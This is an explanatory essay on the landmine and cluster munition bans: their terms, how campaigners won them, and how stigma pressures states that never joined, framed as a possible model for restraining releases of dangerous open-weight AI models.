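# Landmine and cluster munition bans: did stigma restrain states that never joined, and could it restrain the release of dangerous AI models?

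## What do the two treaties ban, and who stayed out?

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008 outlaw two kinds of weapon whose victims are mostly civilians. Campaign groups and middle powers (states such as Canada and Norway, which have diplomatic influence but not the armies of a great power) secured both treaties without the United States, Russia or China. They hoped stigma would make the bans work on those countries anyway. Stigma is shared disapproval of a weapon, and it can harm anyone associated with that weapon socially or politically. The more general question is whether disapproval can restrain actors who never agreed to a rule.

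The same question now comes up about open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters ("weights") anyone can download, run and modify. If a developer that had joined no agreement published the weights of a model that could seriously help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, nobody could recall the copies, so any restraint would have to come before the release.

### How the weapons work

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that its victim sets off, for example by stepping on a pressure plate or walking into a tripwire. Soldiers usually place mines by hand, but Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) also lists aircraft, rockets, artillery, drones and special vehicles that can scatter them. Armies value mines because they slow an enemy without anyone having to guard the ground. Because mines work unattended, they also kill farmers as well as soldiers,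 and they keep killing after a ceasefire. At least 58 states and territories still have antipersonnel mines in the ground, some of them left from the World Wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

A cluster munition is a container, such as a bomb, shell, rocket or missile, that opens in the air and scatters many small explosives called submunitions over a wide area. Submunitions are meant to explode on impact, but many do not, as Human Rights Watch (2026) explained on the release of that year's Cluster Munition Monitor. The duds remain dangerous after the strike, like landmines, until somebody finds and destroys them. Clearance is slow because old submunitions are often too unstable to move, so teams have to blow them up where they lie.

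The figures for recent years come mostly from the Monitor, the campaigns' own research project, which publishes one annual report on mines and another on cluster munitions. The Monitor is not neutral, but it counts only recorded cases, so the true totals are probably higher. For 2025 it recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives, about 84% of them civilians (Associated Press, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high*, ABC News, 2026). In Syria, casualties rose by more than half, to 1,602, after the Assad government fell and people began going home across mined land.

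Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in the same year. Attacks caused 946 of these casualties, nearly all of them in Ukraine, and remnants caused 117, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). Attacks therefore cause far more casualties than remnants in a year with a large war, but the harm from remnants lasts longer. Laos still has millions of them from strikes decades ago.

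### What each treaty forbids

Each party to the Mine Ban Treaty promises "never under any circumstances" to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to assist, encourage or induce anyone else to do so. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) uses almost the same wording to ban cluster munitions. The phrase "under any circumstances" rules out exceptions for self-defence or for a war in which the enemy uses the weapon first.

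Both treaties also oblige members to deal with the weapons that already exist, on somewhat different timetables.

| Duty | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy stockpiles | Within 4 years of becoming bound; no extension | Within 8 years; extensions of up to 4 years at a time |
| Clear contaminated land | Within 10 years; renewable extensions of up to 10 years | Within 10 years, or 10 years from the end of later fighting; renewable extensions of up to 5 years |
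| Weapons a party may keep | The minimum needed for research and training in detection, clearance and destruction | The same, and also for developing counter-measures |
| Help for victims | Parties "in a position to do so" give assistance | Each party must assist victims in areas under its control |

The Mine Ban Treaty has limited means of enforcement, with no court and no standing inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can request an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and a majority of members at a meeting can send up to nine experts to investigate. Most members have complied anyway. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 94 parties that had finished destroying their stocks, more than 55 million mines in all. But Greece missed its deadline in 2008 and Ukraine in 2010, and both still held mines in 2025. With such limited enforcement, compliance depends a good deal on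 reputation, even among states that accepted the law in full.

The Mine Ban Treaty covers any mine designed to explode at "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This leaves out charges that a watching soldier fires by remote control and anti-vehicle mines, which are set off by vehicles. Anti-vehicle mines often carry an anti-handling device, a second fuse that fires when someone tampers with the mine. A person can trigger this fuse, but the treaty still excludes these mines. However, it describes the device as one that reacts to an attempt to tamper with the mine or "otherwise intentionally disturb" it, so a mine with a fuse so sensitive that a passer-by could set it off by accident is hard to fit within the exclusion.

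For states that have joined, the ban covers any mine that a person can set off, no matter how long it stays live. This includes non-persistent mines, which are built to destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions handles technical remedies differently. It defines a cluster munition as a conventional weapon that releases explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. It then leaves out several things that scatter their contents but pose little of the danger: dispensers of flares, smoke or chaff (strips that confuse radar), weapons made only for air defence, and weapons with purely electrical or electronic effects. It also leaves out a munition that meets every one of these conditions:

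- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
- each can detect and engage a single target, such as one tank;
- each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it if it fails to go off;
- each also has a self-deactivating feature, for example a battery that runs down and leaves the fuse dead.

The convention's reason for this exclusion is that such a weapon should avoid both indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from duds. A weapon must meet all the conditions to be excluded, so an ordinary cluster shell with self-destructing bomblets is still illegal because it fails those on number, weight and guidance. The convention does not cover mines, so a canister that scatters antipersonnel mines falls under the Mine Ban Treaty instead.

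### The weaker rules that the large powers accepted

States that refused to join the Mine Ban Treaty can still be bound by other written rules on mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN agreement, limits particular weapons through separate protocols. In May 1996 its members revised the protocol on mines, and the revised version, Amended Protocol II, regulates antipersonnel mines without banning them. The United States is a party, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Convention*, and so are Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and South Korea.

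Under the protocol, every antipersonnel mine must contain enough metal for an ordinary detector to find it. Mines scattered from a distance must be designed so that no more than one in ten remains unexploded after 30 days, with a back-up feature so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. Mines laid by hand are exempt from both limits if the army keeps them inside an area that it marks, fences and watches.

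Supporters of this approach argue that it deals with the main evil, mines that kill children decades after a war, and lets armies keep a useful weapon. If the features work as designed, those later casualties should nearly disappear. Opponents answer that a civilian can set off a non-persistent mine as easily as a soldier can during the weeks when it is live. They add that a clearance team cannot see which unexploded mines are dead, so it has to treat all of them as dangerous. The protocol also still permits long-lived mines in fenced areas, which need guards, and wars tend to draw guards away. The disagreement matters for judging states outside the Mine Ban Treaty, because a government can keep every promise under Amended Protocol II and still use weapons that the treaty forbids. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) makes the same point, describing the "non-persistent" mines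 in American policy as "still banned".

Cluster munitions have no equivalent middle option. The members of the 1980 convention adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded weapons of all kinds, which took effect in 2006, but they never agreed on one to limit the use of cluster munitions. No written rule specifically governs when a state outside the 2008 treaty may use them.

### Who has to obey

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually in two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies it, formally accepting its obligations. A state that did not sign in time can accede instead, which does both at once. A state becomes a party once it has ratified or acceded and the treaty has entered into force for it. A signatory is a state that has signed but not ratified. It must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose, but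 the detailed duties do not yet apply to it. A non-party is any state that has neither ratified nor acceded, including signatories.

Lebanon is the latest example. It deposited its accession to the Mine Ban Treaty with the UN on 1 May 2026. Under the rule quoted in the official notice, the United Nations' *Lebanon* (2026), the treaty takes effect on the first day of the sixth month afterwards, so Lebanon has been bound since 1 November 2026. It must destroy any stocks by November 2030 and clear its minefields by November 2036, unless it obtains more time for clearance.

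The rule of consent has one large exception, customary international law. This is unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that have signed no treaty, although on the usual view a state can escape a new rule by objecting persistently while the rule is forming. The duty to distinguish civilians from combatants is customary law, so a state that fires cluster munitions into a crowded town can break the law even if it never joined the 2008 convention.

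It is much harder to argue that custom now bans the weapons themselves, because both parts of the test, state practice and a sense of legal duty, are in doubt. Landmine Monitor reports that Russia and Myanmar used antipersonnel mines extensively in 2024 and 2025, and that Iran and North Korea also used them along their borders. Eighteen states outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions either make cluster munitions or have not promised never to make them. These states have large armies or live conflicts, so their practice would count most, and few of them behave as if the law forbade them the weapon. Some would accept part of the norm, the shared standard of proper conduct, without accepting a legal duty. For now, then, to "bind" an outsider means to make it politically harder for that state to produce, sell or use the weapon.

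### Membership in December 2026

The Mine Ban Treaty has 162 parties, the total the Associated Press reported in late November 2026. It had 166 for most of the second half of 2025, after the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left, citing the threat from Russia, and Lebanon joined. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Status of Universalization* (2017), a paper from the treaty's presidency, also counted 162 parties, with 35 states outside, so about nine years of recruiting have produced no net gain. Every signatory has now ratified the treaty. The Marshall Islands was the last to do so, in March 2025. Ukraine remains a party, although it declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the other members rejected as unlawful.

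The Convention on Cluster Munitions has 112 parties, which have accepted its full obligations, and 12 signatories, which have not. Its supporters often add the two together and speak of 124 members. Vanuatu joined most recently, in September 2025. Lithuania became the first state to leave in March of that year.

Membership of the mine treaty varies widely by region. Every state in sub-Saharan Africa has joined, as has every state in the Americas except Cuba and the United States, according to *Universalization*, a page on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's site from when the treaty had 164 members. The treaty then bound 34 of the 50 states that had ever produced antipersonnel mines. The main gaps are in Asia, the Middle East and the former Soviet Union.

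Of the eighteen states that produce cluster munitions or reserve the right to, thirteen are outside both treaties: the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt, Myanmar, Singapore, North Korea, South Korea and, since it left the Mine Ban Treaty in early 2026, Poland. The other five, Brazil, Greece, Romania, Turkey and Ukraine, belong to the Mine Ban Treaty but never joined the cluster munition ban. Other states outside the Mine Ban Treaty include Vietnam, Cuba, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Armenia, Azerbaijan and Lithuania, which has left both treaties. Laos, whose fields still contain many old American submunitions, has joined the cluster munition ban and hosted its review conference in September 2026, but has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

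## How were the bans won?

Both bans grew out of frustration with the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN agreement behind the weaker rules on mines. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The United States, Russia, China and India all said they still needed mines, so no ban could pass there. Campaigners and sympathetic governments therefore took up mines outside the CCW in 1996, and cluster munitions ten years later. They wrote each treaty at a conference where the great powers had no veto.

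### The campaign against mines

In 1994 every government still regarded mines as lawful weapons, according to *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000). Kenneth Rutherford, a political scientist, lost his legs to a mine in Somalia and co-founded a survivors' organisation, so he writes as a participant as well as a scholar.

Most of the groups that changed governments' minds were charities that already worked with the injured. In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico International, a German medical charity, agreed to start a joint campaign. Six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992, calling for a ban with no exceptions. By 1999 it had more than 1,400 member groups in about 90 countries.

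For a while the United States was ahead of most governments in restricting landmines. In 1992 Senator Patrick Leahy of Vermont persuaded Congress to stop American mine exports, and a year later the Senate voted 100–0 to extend the moratorium. In September 1994 President Clinton called at the UN for steps towards the "eventual elimination" of mines. The political scientist Kirkey contrasts this speech with Clinton's refusal to sign the treaty three years later. Belgium passed the first national ban in March 1995.

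CCW members met in 1995 and 1996 to revise their protocol on mines, but could agree only on the limits in Amended Protocol II. The campaign used the meetings to find allies. It gave journalists a "good guy" list of governments that supported a ban, and Canada included campaigners in its delegation.

In October 1996 Canada hosted a conference of governments that favoured a ban on landmines. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a treaty that nobody had yet negotiated. Most of the diplomats present had no warning. The deadline left little time for the slow bargaining usual in arms control, and governments had to decide quickly whether to join.

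In these talks, which came to be called the Ottawa Process, a government also had to endorse a declaration agreed in Brussels in June 1997 before it could take a full part in the final round (Borrie 2008, *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*). A government that wanted to weaken the treaty therefore had to support the treaty's aim in public first.

Policy changes by South Africa and Britain in 1997 helped the process. South Africa, which had made mines and used them heavily in neighbouring countries, announced an immediate ban in February, just before a campaign conference in Mozambique. In Britain, the Labour Party promised a ban before it won the May election. It at first kept a right to use mines in exceptional circumstances, then gave that up too. Rutherford credits this last step to the charities and Diana, Princess of Wales, who had visited Angola with the British Red Cross in January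 and called for a ban. One official called her a "loose cannon" for contradicting government policy. She and the charities probably helped, but their influence is hard to separate from Labour's existing commitment to a ban. Britain's change left the United States without the ally whose position had been closest to its own.

### The American demands at Oslo

On 18 August 1997, two weeks before the final talks opened in Oslo, the Clinton administration announced that it would take part, as Leklem reported for the Arms Control Association. Its delegation brought five linked demands, which other governments had to accept or reject together:

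- an exception for mines in Korea;
- a delay before the treaty took effect;
- a narrower definition of an antipersonnel mine;
- stricter verification;
- a right to withdraw in a national emergency.

The argument for keeping mines in Korea was the easiest to follow. The United States had 37,000 troops there facing a large North Korean army, and the White House's *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea* (1997) set a goal of having alternatives ready by 2006. On this view, the United States was asking for time and would give up the mines once its soldiers had a replacement.

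The definition mattered because of American "mixed" systems, which scatter anti-tank mines together with antipersonnel mines. The antipersonnel mines stop enemy soldiers from removing the anti-tank mines. The administration proposed to reclassify the antipersonnel mines in these systems as submunitions or anti-handling devices, which would have put them outside the ban. The campaign's American branch replied with a press release headed "When Is an Antipersonnel Landmine Not a Mine?—When It Is American".

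Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support some of the American demands, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group. Most governments, especially those with mines in their own soil, wanted an early ban with no exceptions. Cloud's *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines* reported that some said the American changes would gut the treaty. Their worry was reasonable, since many armies could name a border they considered as dangerous as Korea's.

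On 16 September the Americans asked for a day's delay to look for support. They found too little, and delegates approved the draft the next day, the broadcaster RFE/RL (1997) reported. The Americans could not have blocked it, because the conference could settle disputes by a vote. Axworthy told reporters that "we were not prepared to pay any price" for the American signature (Salon, 1997).

Clinton announced the same day that he could not "in good conscience" sign the treaty, citing his country's "unique responsibilities" for security around the world (White House (1997)). Time's *No Clean Sweep for Mines* reported that he had pressed the Pentagon to accept it, but the military chiefs would not agree. The magazine saw no chance that the Senate would ratify the treaty against their advice, so the United States would probably not have become a party even if Clinton had signed.

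Joyce and Black (1997) reported in *US scuppers global landmine ban* that nearly 90 governments supported the Oslo text. In early December 122 states signed it in Ottawa. A few days later the campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, received the Nobel Peace Prize. Human Rights Watch (2017) recalls that the prize committee hoped the campaign would become "a model for similar processes in the future".

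### How campaigners made an ordinary weapon shameful

Nearly every army had used mines, so campaigners had to change how people saw a familiar weapon. *Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, describes how they did it. They publicized the problem with casualty figures, photographs and survivors' testimony. They built networks of surgeons, mine clearers, veterans, churches and friendly officials, so that a minister heard the same demand at home and abroad. They also used what Price called "grafting", attaching the new norm to older ones, especially the rule against indiscriminate attacks and the horror of chemical weapons. And they shifted the burden of proof by making governments that wanted to keep mines justify themselves in public.

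The legal part of this argument rested on a 1977 rule that a commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. A mine may explode years later under someone nobody foresaw, so campaigners said that a commander could not weigh that harm at all. They also argued that mines are indiscriminate by nature. Robert Sherman, an American arms control official, answered that no shell or bomb can tell a child from a soldier either. This is true, but a gunner can at least choose a target and a moment, while a soldier who lays a mine cannot control who sets it off or when. Sherman conceded that mines differ from other weapons in how long they last.

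Campaign leaders argued that the military benefit of mines was too small to justify the harm. They did not claim that mines were useless, which would have drawn them into an argument with generals about tactics. They also found soldiers to make the case with them. In April 1996 fifteen retired American military leaders, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the 1991 Gulf War coalition, signed a full-page letter in the *New York Times* supporting a ban. South Africa's defence minister later told Rutherford that Schwarzkopf's support had greatly influenced his government.

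Rutherford explains the campaign as agenda-setting at two levels. Campaigners first drew attention to mines, mainly through shocking numbers and victims' stories, and then persuaded people to see them as a humanitarian problem. The humanitarian framing opened the debate to aid workers, religious groups and Princess Diana, who had little standing in an argument about military tactics. It also put the weapon's defenders in an awkward position, because they expressed sympathy for mine victims while arguing to keep mines.

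Some early estimates of the number of mines were far too high. One put 35 million in Afghanistan. Others later cut this to 10 million, but even that would have required Soviet forces to lay about 3,000 a day for nine years. Early reports said that Iraq laid 9 million mines around the 1991 Gulf War, but a later survey found about 1.7 million. Few people questioned such figures until the last months before the signing, when the treaty already had momentum. Some governments made up their minds with a false idea of the scale of the problem, but the exaggeration did not undermine the main argument, because the injuries were real. A 1991 study found more than 30,000 amputees among Cambodia's 8.5 million people.

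Rutherford admits that his account leaves open how much all this persuaded governments to sign. In a Gallup survey of 21 countries, 83% of Russians and 82% of Indians wanted their country to sign, compared with 60% of Americans, and none of the three governments did. Geography also mattered. In March 1999, 71% of states in the Middle East and North Africa were outside the treaty, compared with only 6% of those in the Americas, where fewer governments feared invasion. Security needs therefore explain much about who signed, but not why governments took up the subject in the 1990s, since armies had laid mines on a huge scale in Afghanistan and Cambodia a decade earlier and no ban had followed.

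### Repeating the method for cluster munitions

Israel's large-scale use of cluster munitions in southern Lebanon in July and August 2006 gave campaigners a new opportunity. That November, CCW members could agree only to hold more expert talks. Norway's foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, then announced a conference outside the CCW, and the Oslo Process began. Norway ran it with Austria, the Holy See, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Peru, in close partnership with a new alliance of campaign groups, the Cluster Munition Coalition.

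In February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments at the first meeting promised to conclude by the end of 2008 a treaty banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". France, Germany and Britain could accept this wording because it left them free to argue that their own weapons caused no such harm.

Most of the later negotiation was about which weapons the phrase covered. A group of mainly American allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, wanted to exempt weapons with features such as self-destruct mechanisms. A large group of mainly developing countries, prominent among them Lebanon, Indonesia and Costa Rica, wanted no exemptions, so the organisers nicknamed them the "teetotallers".

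The organisers drafted the text in a way that helped the stricter side. For the Vienna meeting in December 2007, they dropped the words about unacceptable harm, treated every cluster munition as banned and left a few blank spaces for exclusions. A government that wanted to keep a weapon now had to persuade the others to add an exclusion for it. Price had described campaigners making governments justify their weapons in public debate, and the Vienna draft also required governments to justify them.

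The M85, a submunition that several of these allies owned, failed the test. Some versions are designed to destroy themselves if they do not explode on impact, and their owners presented this as a solution to duds. At Vienna, two Norwegian organisations and a British bomb disposal expert presented a study that combined Norwegian test data with ground surveys in southern Lebanon. The study showed how such submunitions fail in practice and, according to Borrie, made a strong impression on the delegates.

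The United States stayed out of the Oslo Process, but in June 2007 it changed its position and said it would support negotiations on cluster munitions inside the CCW. Some observers saw this as an attempt to draw governments away from Oslo. The CCW had little to offer them, since its members agreed only to "negotiate a proposal", and in January 2008 their one-page draft definition contained 40 sets of square brackets, which mark words in dispute. Meanwhile the Oslo Process grew from 49 governments at its first meeting to 138 at Vienna, many of them from countries contaminated by cluster munitions.

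### Britain changes sides

Britain had supported the Oslo declaration, but it went to the final conference in Dublin in May 2008 hoping to keep some of its weapons. Its delegation fought hardest to keep the M73, a submunition for rockets fired from Apache helicopters. Britain also worried about American bases on its territory, such as Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. The United States probably kept cluster munitions at many of them, and Britain was legally responsible for the bases even though it did not control them in practice.

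On 19 May, the day the conference opened, several retired British generals urged the government in *The Times* to give up its remaining cluster munitions. Two days later Prime Minister Gordon Brown's spokesperson said Brown had asked the Ministry of Defence to reassess the weapons. On 28 May, with the talks almost over, Brown announced that Britain would support a ban on all cluster bombs, including those its forces still had in service.

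Britain won part of what it wanted in return. Article 21 of the treaty lets members' forces operate alongside a non-party that might use cluster munitions, although members must try to discourage that use. Other delegations rejected a British clause that would have expressly allowed members to host foreign forces engaged in banned activities, because they saw it as a loophole. The Cluster Munition Coalition sharply criticised the article even without that clause.

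The political scientist Margarita Petrova attributes Britain's change of position to two pressures, "rhetorical entrapment" and "normative enticement". Rhetorical entrapment is pressure on a state to act on a principle it has publicly endorsed. Britain faced this pressure because it had endorsed the Oslo declaration, and every study of failed submunitions made it harder to support the declaration while defending the weapons.

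Enticement fits Petrova's broader argument about both treaties in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development* (2019). She argues that praise and the wish to lead mattered more in the early stages than the causes scholars often assume, which are campaigners shaming the governments that lag behind and governments copying their peers. She also argues that opposition from the great powers can help a new norm take off. A plausible reason is that a middle power gains more credit for leading when the United States refuses to.

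The campaigners' "good guy" list and the race among politicians in 1997 to champion the mine ban both support her point about praise. At Dublin, Zambia also commended Brown's announcement when it endorsed the text on behalf of the African states. But praise works best on governments that want a humanitarian reputation, so it helps explain why Canada and Britain supported the bans but is less likely to persuade Russia.

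The Irish chair knew he could get a treaty without Britain, but he feared that other American allies with stockpiles would find it harder to join if Britain stayed out. On 30 May 2008, 107 governments adopted the text, and 94 states signed it in Oslo that December.

### A strict treaty or an inclusive one

At both conferences, the organisers could have tried to win the great powers' support by weakening the text, and American officials thought they should. Stephen Mull of the State Department argued in May 2008 that a treaty could not solve the humanitarian problem unless all the major producers and users agreed to it. This is a serious argument, because a treaty may save few lives if the states that give up a weapon are mostly those that seldom use it. A modest rule that bound the United States, Russia and China could save more.

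No such rule was available for cluster munitions, though. Borrie points out that the Oslo Process existed because the major users had failed to agree on one in the CCW, where Russia was still rejecting any new restrictions in late 2007. There was more of a choice over mines. In 1997 the United States was offering to join a ban if it got its exceptions, and with the military chiefs satisfied, the Senate might have ratified it.

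Leahy, who had fought for an American ban for years, still opposed that bargain. He said a treaty based on stigmatising a weapon "cannot have different standards for different nations". If mines were acceptable in Korea, any government could claim that its own circumstances were special. The narrower definition would also have let every member, not only the United States, keep mixed systems.

The two sides disagreed partly about how treaties work. Adam Bower notes in *Authority in the Breach* that most people expect a treaty to have little effect on states that don't join. On that view, a treaty without the United States would have little influence on what its army did. Supporters of the strict text were betting that a clear ban could also put pressure on states outside it, and that each exception would weaken the ban.

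The bans' supporters were more flexible about other terms than about the bans themselves. Rutherford records that campaigners accepted weak verification in the Mine Ban Treaty so that fear of intrusive inspections would not keep governments away. In Dublin the organisers accepted Article 21 for the sake of American allies. They also accepted an exclusion that spared some German, French and Swedish weapons with target-seeking submunitions. These concessions went to governments that were ready to join.

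## How can a ban cost states that never joined?

Neither treaty gives its members any power to punish a state outside it. Any consequences such a state faces for keeping or using a banned weapon come through its existing relationships with other governments, its own legislators, and the companies and banks behind its arms industry. Over time, the ban can also change how the state's armed forces store the weapon, train with it and decide whether to use it.

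### Exposure and argument

The Monitor's researchers profile every country's policy, whether or not it has joined the ban, and each year they name the states that used, made or supplied the weapons. Campaigners then ask members to condemn those states, as Human Rights Watch did in *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026), published just before the review conference in Laos. A named government can admit the charge, deny it or stay silent.

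Ukraine may have received cluster munitions from countries other than the United States since 2022, but every government named in reports of such transfers has denied sending them, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*. The denials suggest that these governments expected some harm from being known as suppliers. They don't prove that stigma was the reason, because a government might also hide arms deliveries to Ukraine to avoid trouble with Russia.

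Exposing the use of these weapons takes evidence, which is hard to collect during a war. The policy researcher Nicolo Scarpat said in The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) that campaigners had heard allegations that Israel or the United States used cluster munitions in Iran in 2026, but could not verify them independently. Silence can also help a state avoid exposure. The United States neither confirmed nor denied using cluster munitions in a 2009 strike in Yemen, according to a campaign release that Common Dreams (2010) carried.

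Rhetorical entrapment, which Petrova saw in Britain's change of position in 2008, can also affect a government that never joins. When campaigners point out that its policy contradicts an aim it has endorsed, the government can retract the endorsement, which is embarrassing, or move its policy somewhat closer to that aim. If it moves, campaigners judge its next decision by the new policy.

The Obama administration went through these steps over mines. Its first review, in 2009, kept the policy of President George W. Bush, who had rejected a ban. After a public outcry, the administration promised a fuller review, which led in 2014 to a decision not to use antipersonnel mines outside Korea. The political scientists Naomi Egel and Adam Bower describe this history in *Undermining Norms* (Just Security, 2021) and see the same pattern in April 2021, when a Pentagon official indicated that President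 Biden would keep Donald Trump's looser rules, critics objected, and the administration soon announced a review. Biden had promised during his campaign to undo those rules, so the critics were pressing a government that already partly agreed with them.

Entrapment works only on states that have endorsed the norm to some degree. In December 2025, 138 states voted for a UN resolution supporting the Convention on Cluster Munitions, including 25 that had not joined it, according to Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of that year's Monitor. Campaigners can remind those 25 governments of their vote. They have less to cite when pressing Russia and the United States, which cast the only two votes against the resolution.

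### Allies that have joined

Members of a ban promise not to "assist" anyone with the banned weapon. This affects a non-member that fights alongside them, because modern operations depend on shared bases, transport, refuelling and intelligence. Before using the weapon, the non-member's planners have to ask which allied soldiers would be involved and whether their governments would allow it. Using a different weapon is often easier. In the Los Angeles Times article *Trump expansion of U.S. land mine use may cause more civilian casualties* (2020), critics of Trump's mine policy warned that even the expectation of American use made cooperation with allies harder.

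The Mine Ban Treaty has no special rule for joint operations, so each member has to decide for itself what counts as assistance. In the Convention on Cluster Munitions, Article 21, the concession to American allies at Dublin, has four parts:

- Members must encourage other states to join.
- They must tell the non-parties they work with about their own obligations, promote the convention's norms and make their "best efforts" to discourage the use of cluster munitions.
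- "Notwithstanding" the ban in Article 1, their forces may take part in operations with non-parties that might do things the convention forbids to members.
- Even then, a member may not itself make, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use cluster munitions. It also may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition.

A British officer may therefore serve in an American-led headquarters while American aircraft drop cluster bombs, but may not ask for cluster bombs when Britain alone chooses the weapons.

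The article is less clear about help that falls between these two cases, such as refuelling the aircraft. Campaigners say the article lets members join the operation but leaves the ban on assistance in force. On a broader reading, the word "notwithstanding" suspends that ban for as long as the joint operation lasts. That reading would remove most of the practical difficulty for the United States, leaving only the duty to discourage use.

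Members have sometimes described that duty more broadly than Article 21 does. A draft declaration for the 2026 review conference referred to a duty to discourage non-parties "in every possible way" from developing, producing, stockpiling or transferring cluster munitions, as well as from using them (Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2026).

Weapons stored on an ally's territory raise a similar problem. A member must not stockpile cluster munitions, but the treaty does not expressly address whether a member may let a foreign army keep its own stocks on the member's territory. Norway and Britain confirmed that the United States had removed its cluster munitions from their territory. This is a clear case of a non-party changing its practice because its hosts had joined, although moving the weapons did not reduce the American stockpile.

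Germany, also a member, has been less of an obstacle. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, and the Cluster Munition Coalition reports that some of the weapons passed through Germany. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a plan to send Ukraine nearly 50,000 more from Turkey, and the companies involved included firms from Bulgaria, another member, according to Handicap International. Norway and Britain had acted in peacetime, but allies had a strong reason not to obstruct weapons going to a country under invasion.

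### Legislators at home

Legislators can block money, restrict exports and force officials to answer questions. An international ban gives legislators who already dislike a weapon a stronger case, because they can point out that their country's policy differs from that of its allies. Senator Leahy's export moratorium came before the Mine Ban Treaty, but the treaty helped make it permanent in practice. According to Just Security, the United States had still not resumed transfers of antipersonnel mines by 2021.

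In a more modest case, a group of senators and representatives asked the Pentagon for information in May 2020, after the Trump administration had loosened the rules on mines that January. The Pentagon disclosed in its August reply that it planned a new weapon to block movement across ground, which would include antipersonnel mines. The legislators made the programme public early enough for opponents to campaign against it, though they did not stop it.

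Support in a legislature is often weaker than it looks. In 2010, 68 US senators endorsed the idea of joining the Mine Ban Treaty, one more than the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty. No president asked the Senate to vote on the treaty, so none of the 68 had to keep that position when the military chiefs objected. In Russia, China or North Korea, legislators have little power to stop the government from using a weapon.

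### Investors, banks and manufacturers

Arms companies need shareholders and loans, and many of the largest funds and banks are in countries that have joined the bans. The Convention on Cluster Munitions does not mention investment, but it forbids assisting production, and campaigners argue that financing a producer does that. Some members have written this view into law.

Belgium became the first country to ban investment in cluster munition producers in 2007, a year before the convention existed, according to Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign against financing these weapons. Ten other members of the convention have since passed bans: Ireland, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Samoa, Spain and Switzerland.

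A national ban on investing in producers can leave large gaps. For example, an index fund automatically buys shares in every company on a market list, so a law that exempts such funds still lets savers' money reach producers. Stop Explosive Investments (2018) advised governments to cover every kind of lending, investment and asset management, with no exception for index funds. It also recommended that the law bind private institutions and have some body check that they comply.

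Investors can also act where no law requires it. Many keep an exclusion list of companies whose shares or bonds they will not hold. Norway's government pension fund began excluding cluster munition producers in 2005. The Dutch peace organisation PAX campaigned by listing the producers, the institutions that financed them and the institutions with good policies against doing so. In 2018 it counted 88 financial institutions with about $9 billion in seven producers, down from 166 institutions and $31 billion the year before. Part of the fall came from American companies leaving the business, because PAX no longer counted their investors.

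When a fund excludes a company and sells its shares, the share price probably falls little, because another fund can buy them. Exclusion does more harm when a company makes cluster munitions as a sideline and risks losing investors for the whole business. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, was in that position when it announced in 2016 that it would stop making them.

State-owned companies are much harder to pressure, since they can do without foreign investors. Other producers have kept selling with few signs of embarrassment. The Cluster Munition Coalition reported that Indian and South Korean companies promoted cluster munitions at an arms fair in Paris in June 2024, although both the convention and French law forbid this in France.

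A manufacturer's exit does not end a country's production for good, either. Israel said in 2020 that its last known maker had stopped, The National noted, but in September 2025 it signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions and transfer them to the United States. Pressure on companies can raise a weapon's cost and delay its delivery, but a determined government can usually find another supplier.

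### Changes inside the armed forces

A government that wants to avoid criticism may stop letting officers in the field decide whether to use a weapon. A commander who needs the president's permission has to send a request through lawyers, diplomats and political advisers, who are more likely than the commander to consider how allies and the press will react. Officers who expect a refusal or a long wait are likely to plan without the weapon.

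American forces needed the president's approval to use antipersonnel mines from 1996 until January 2020. Trump then gave the decision to combatant commanders, the generals and admirals who run American operations in each part of the world, but the White House allowed them to use mines only "in exceptional circumstances". In December 2025, an interim policy from the Department of War (2025), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, gave commanders the same authority again. They do not need permission first, but they must inform the secretary as soon as practicable after authorising use.

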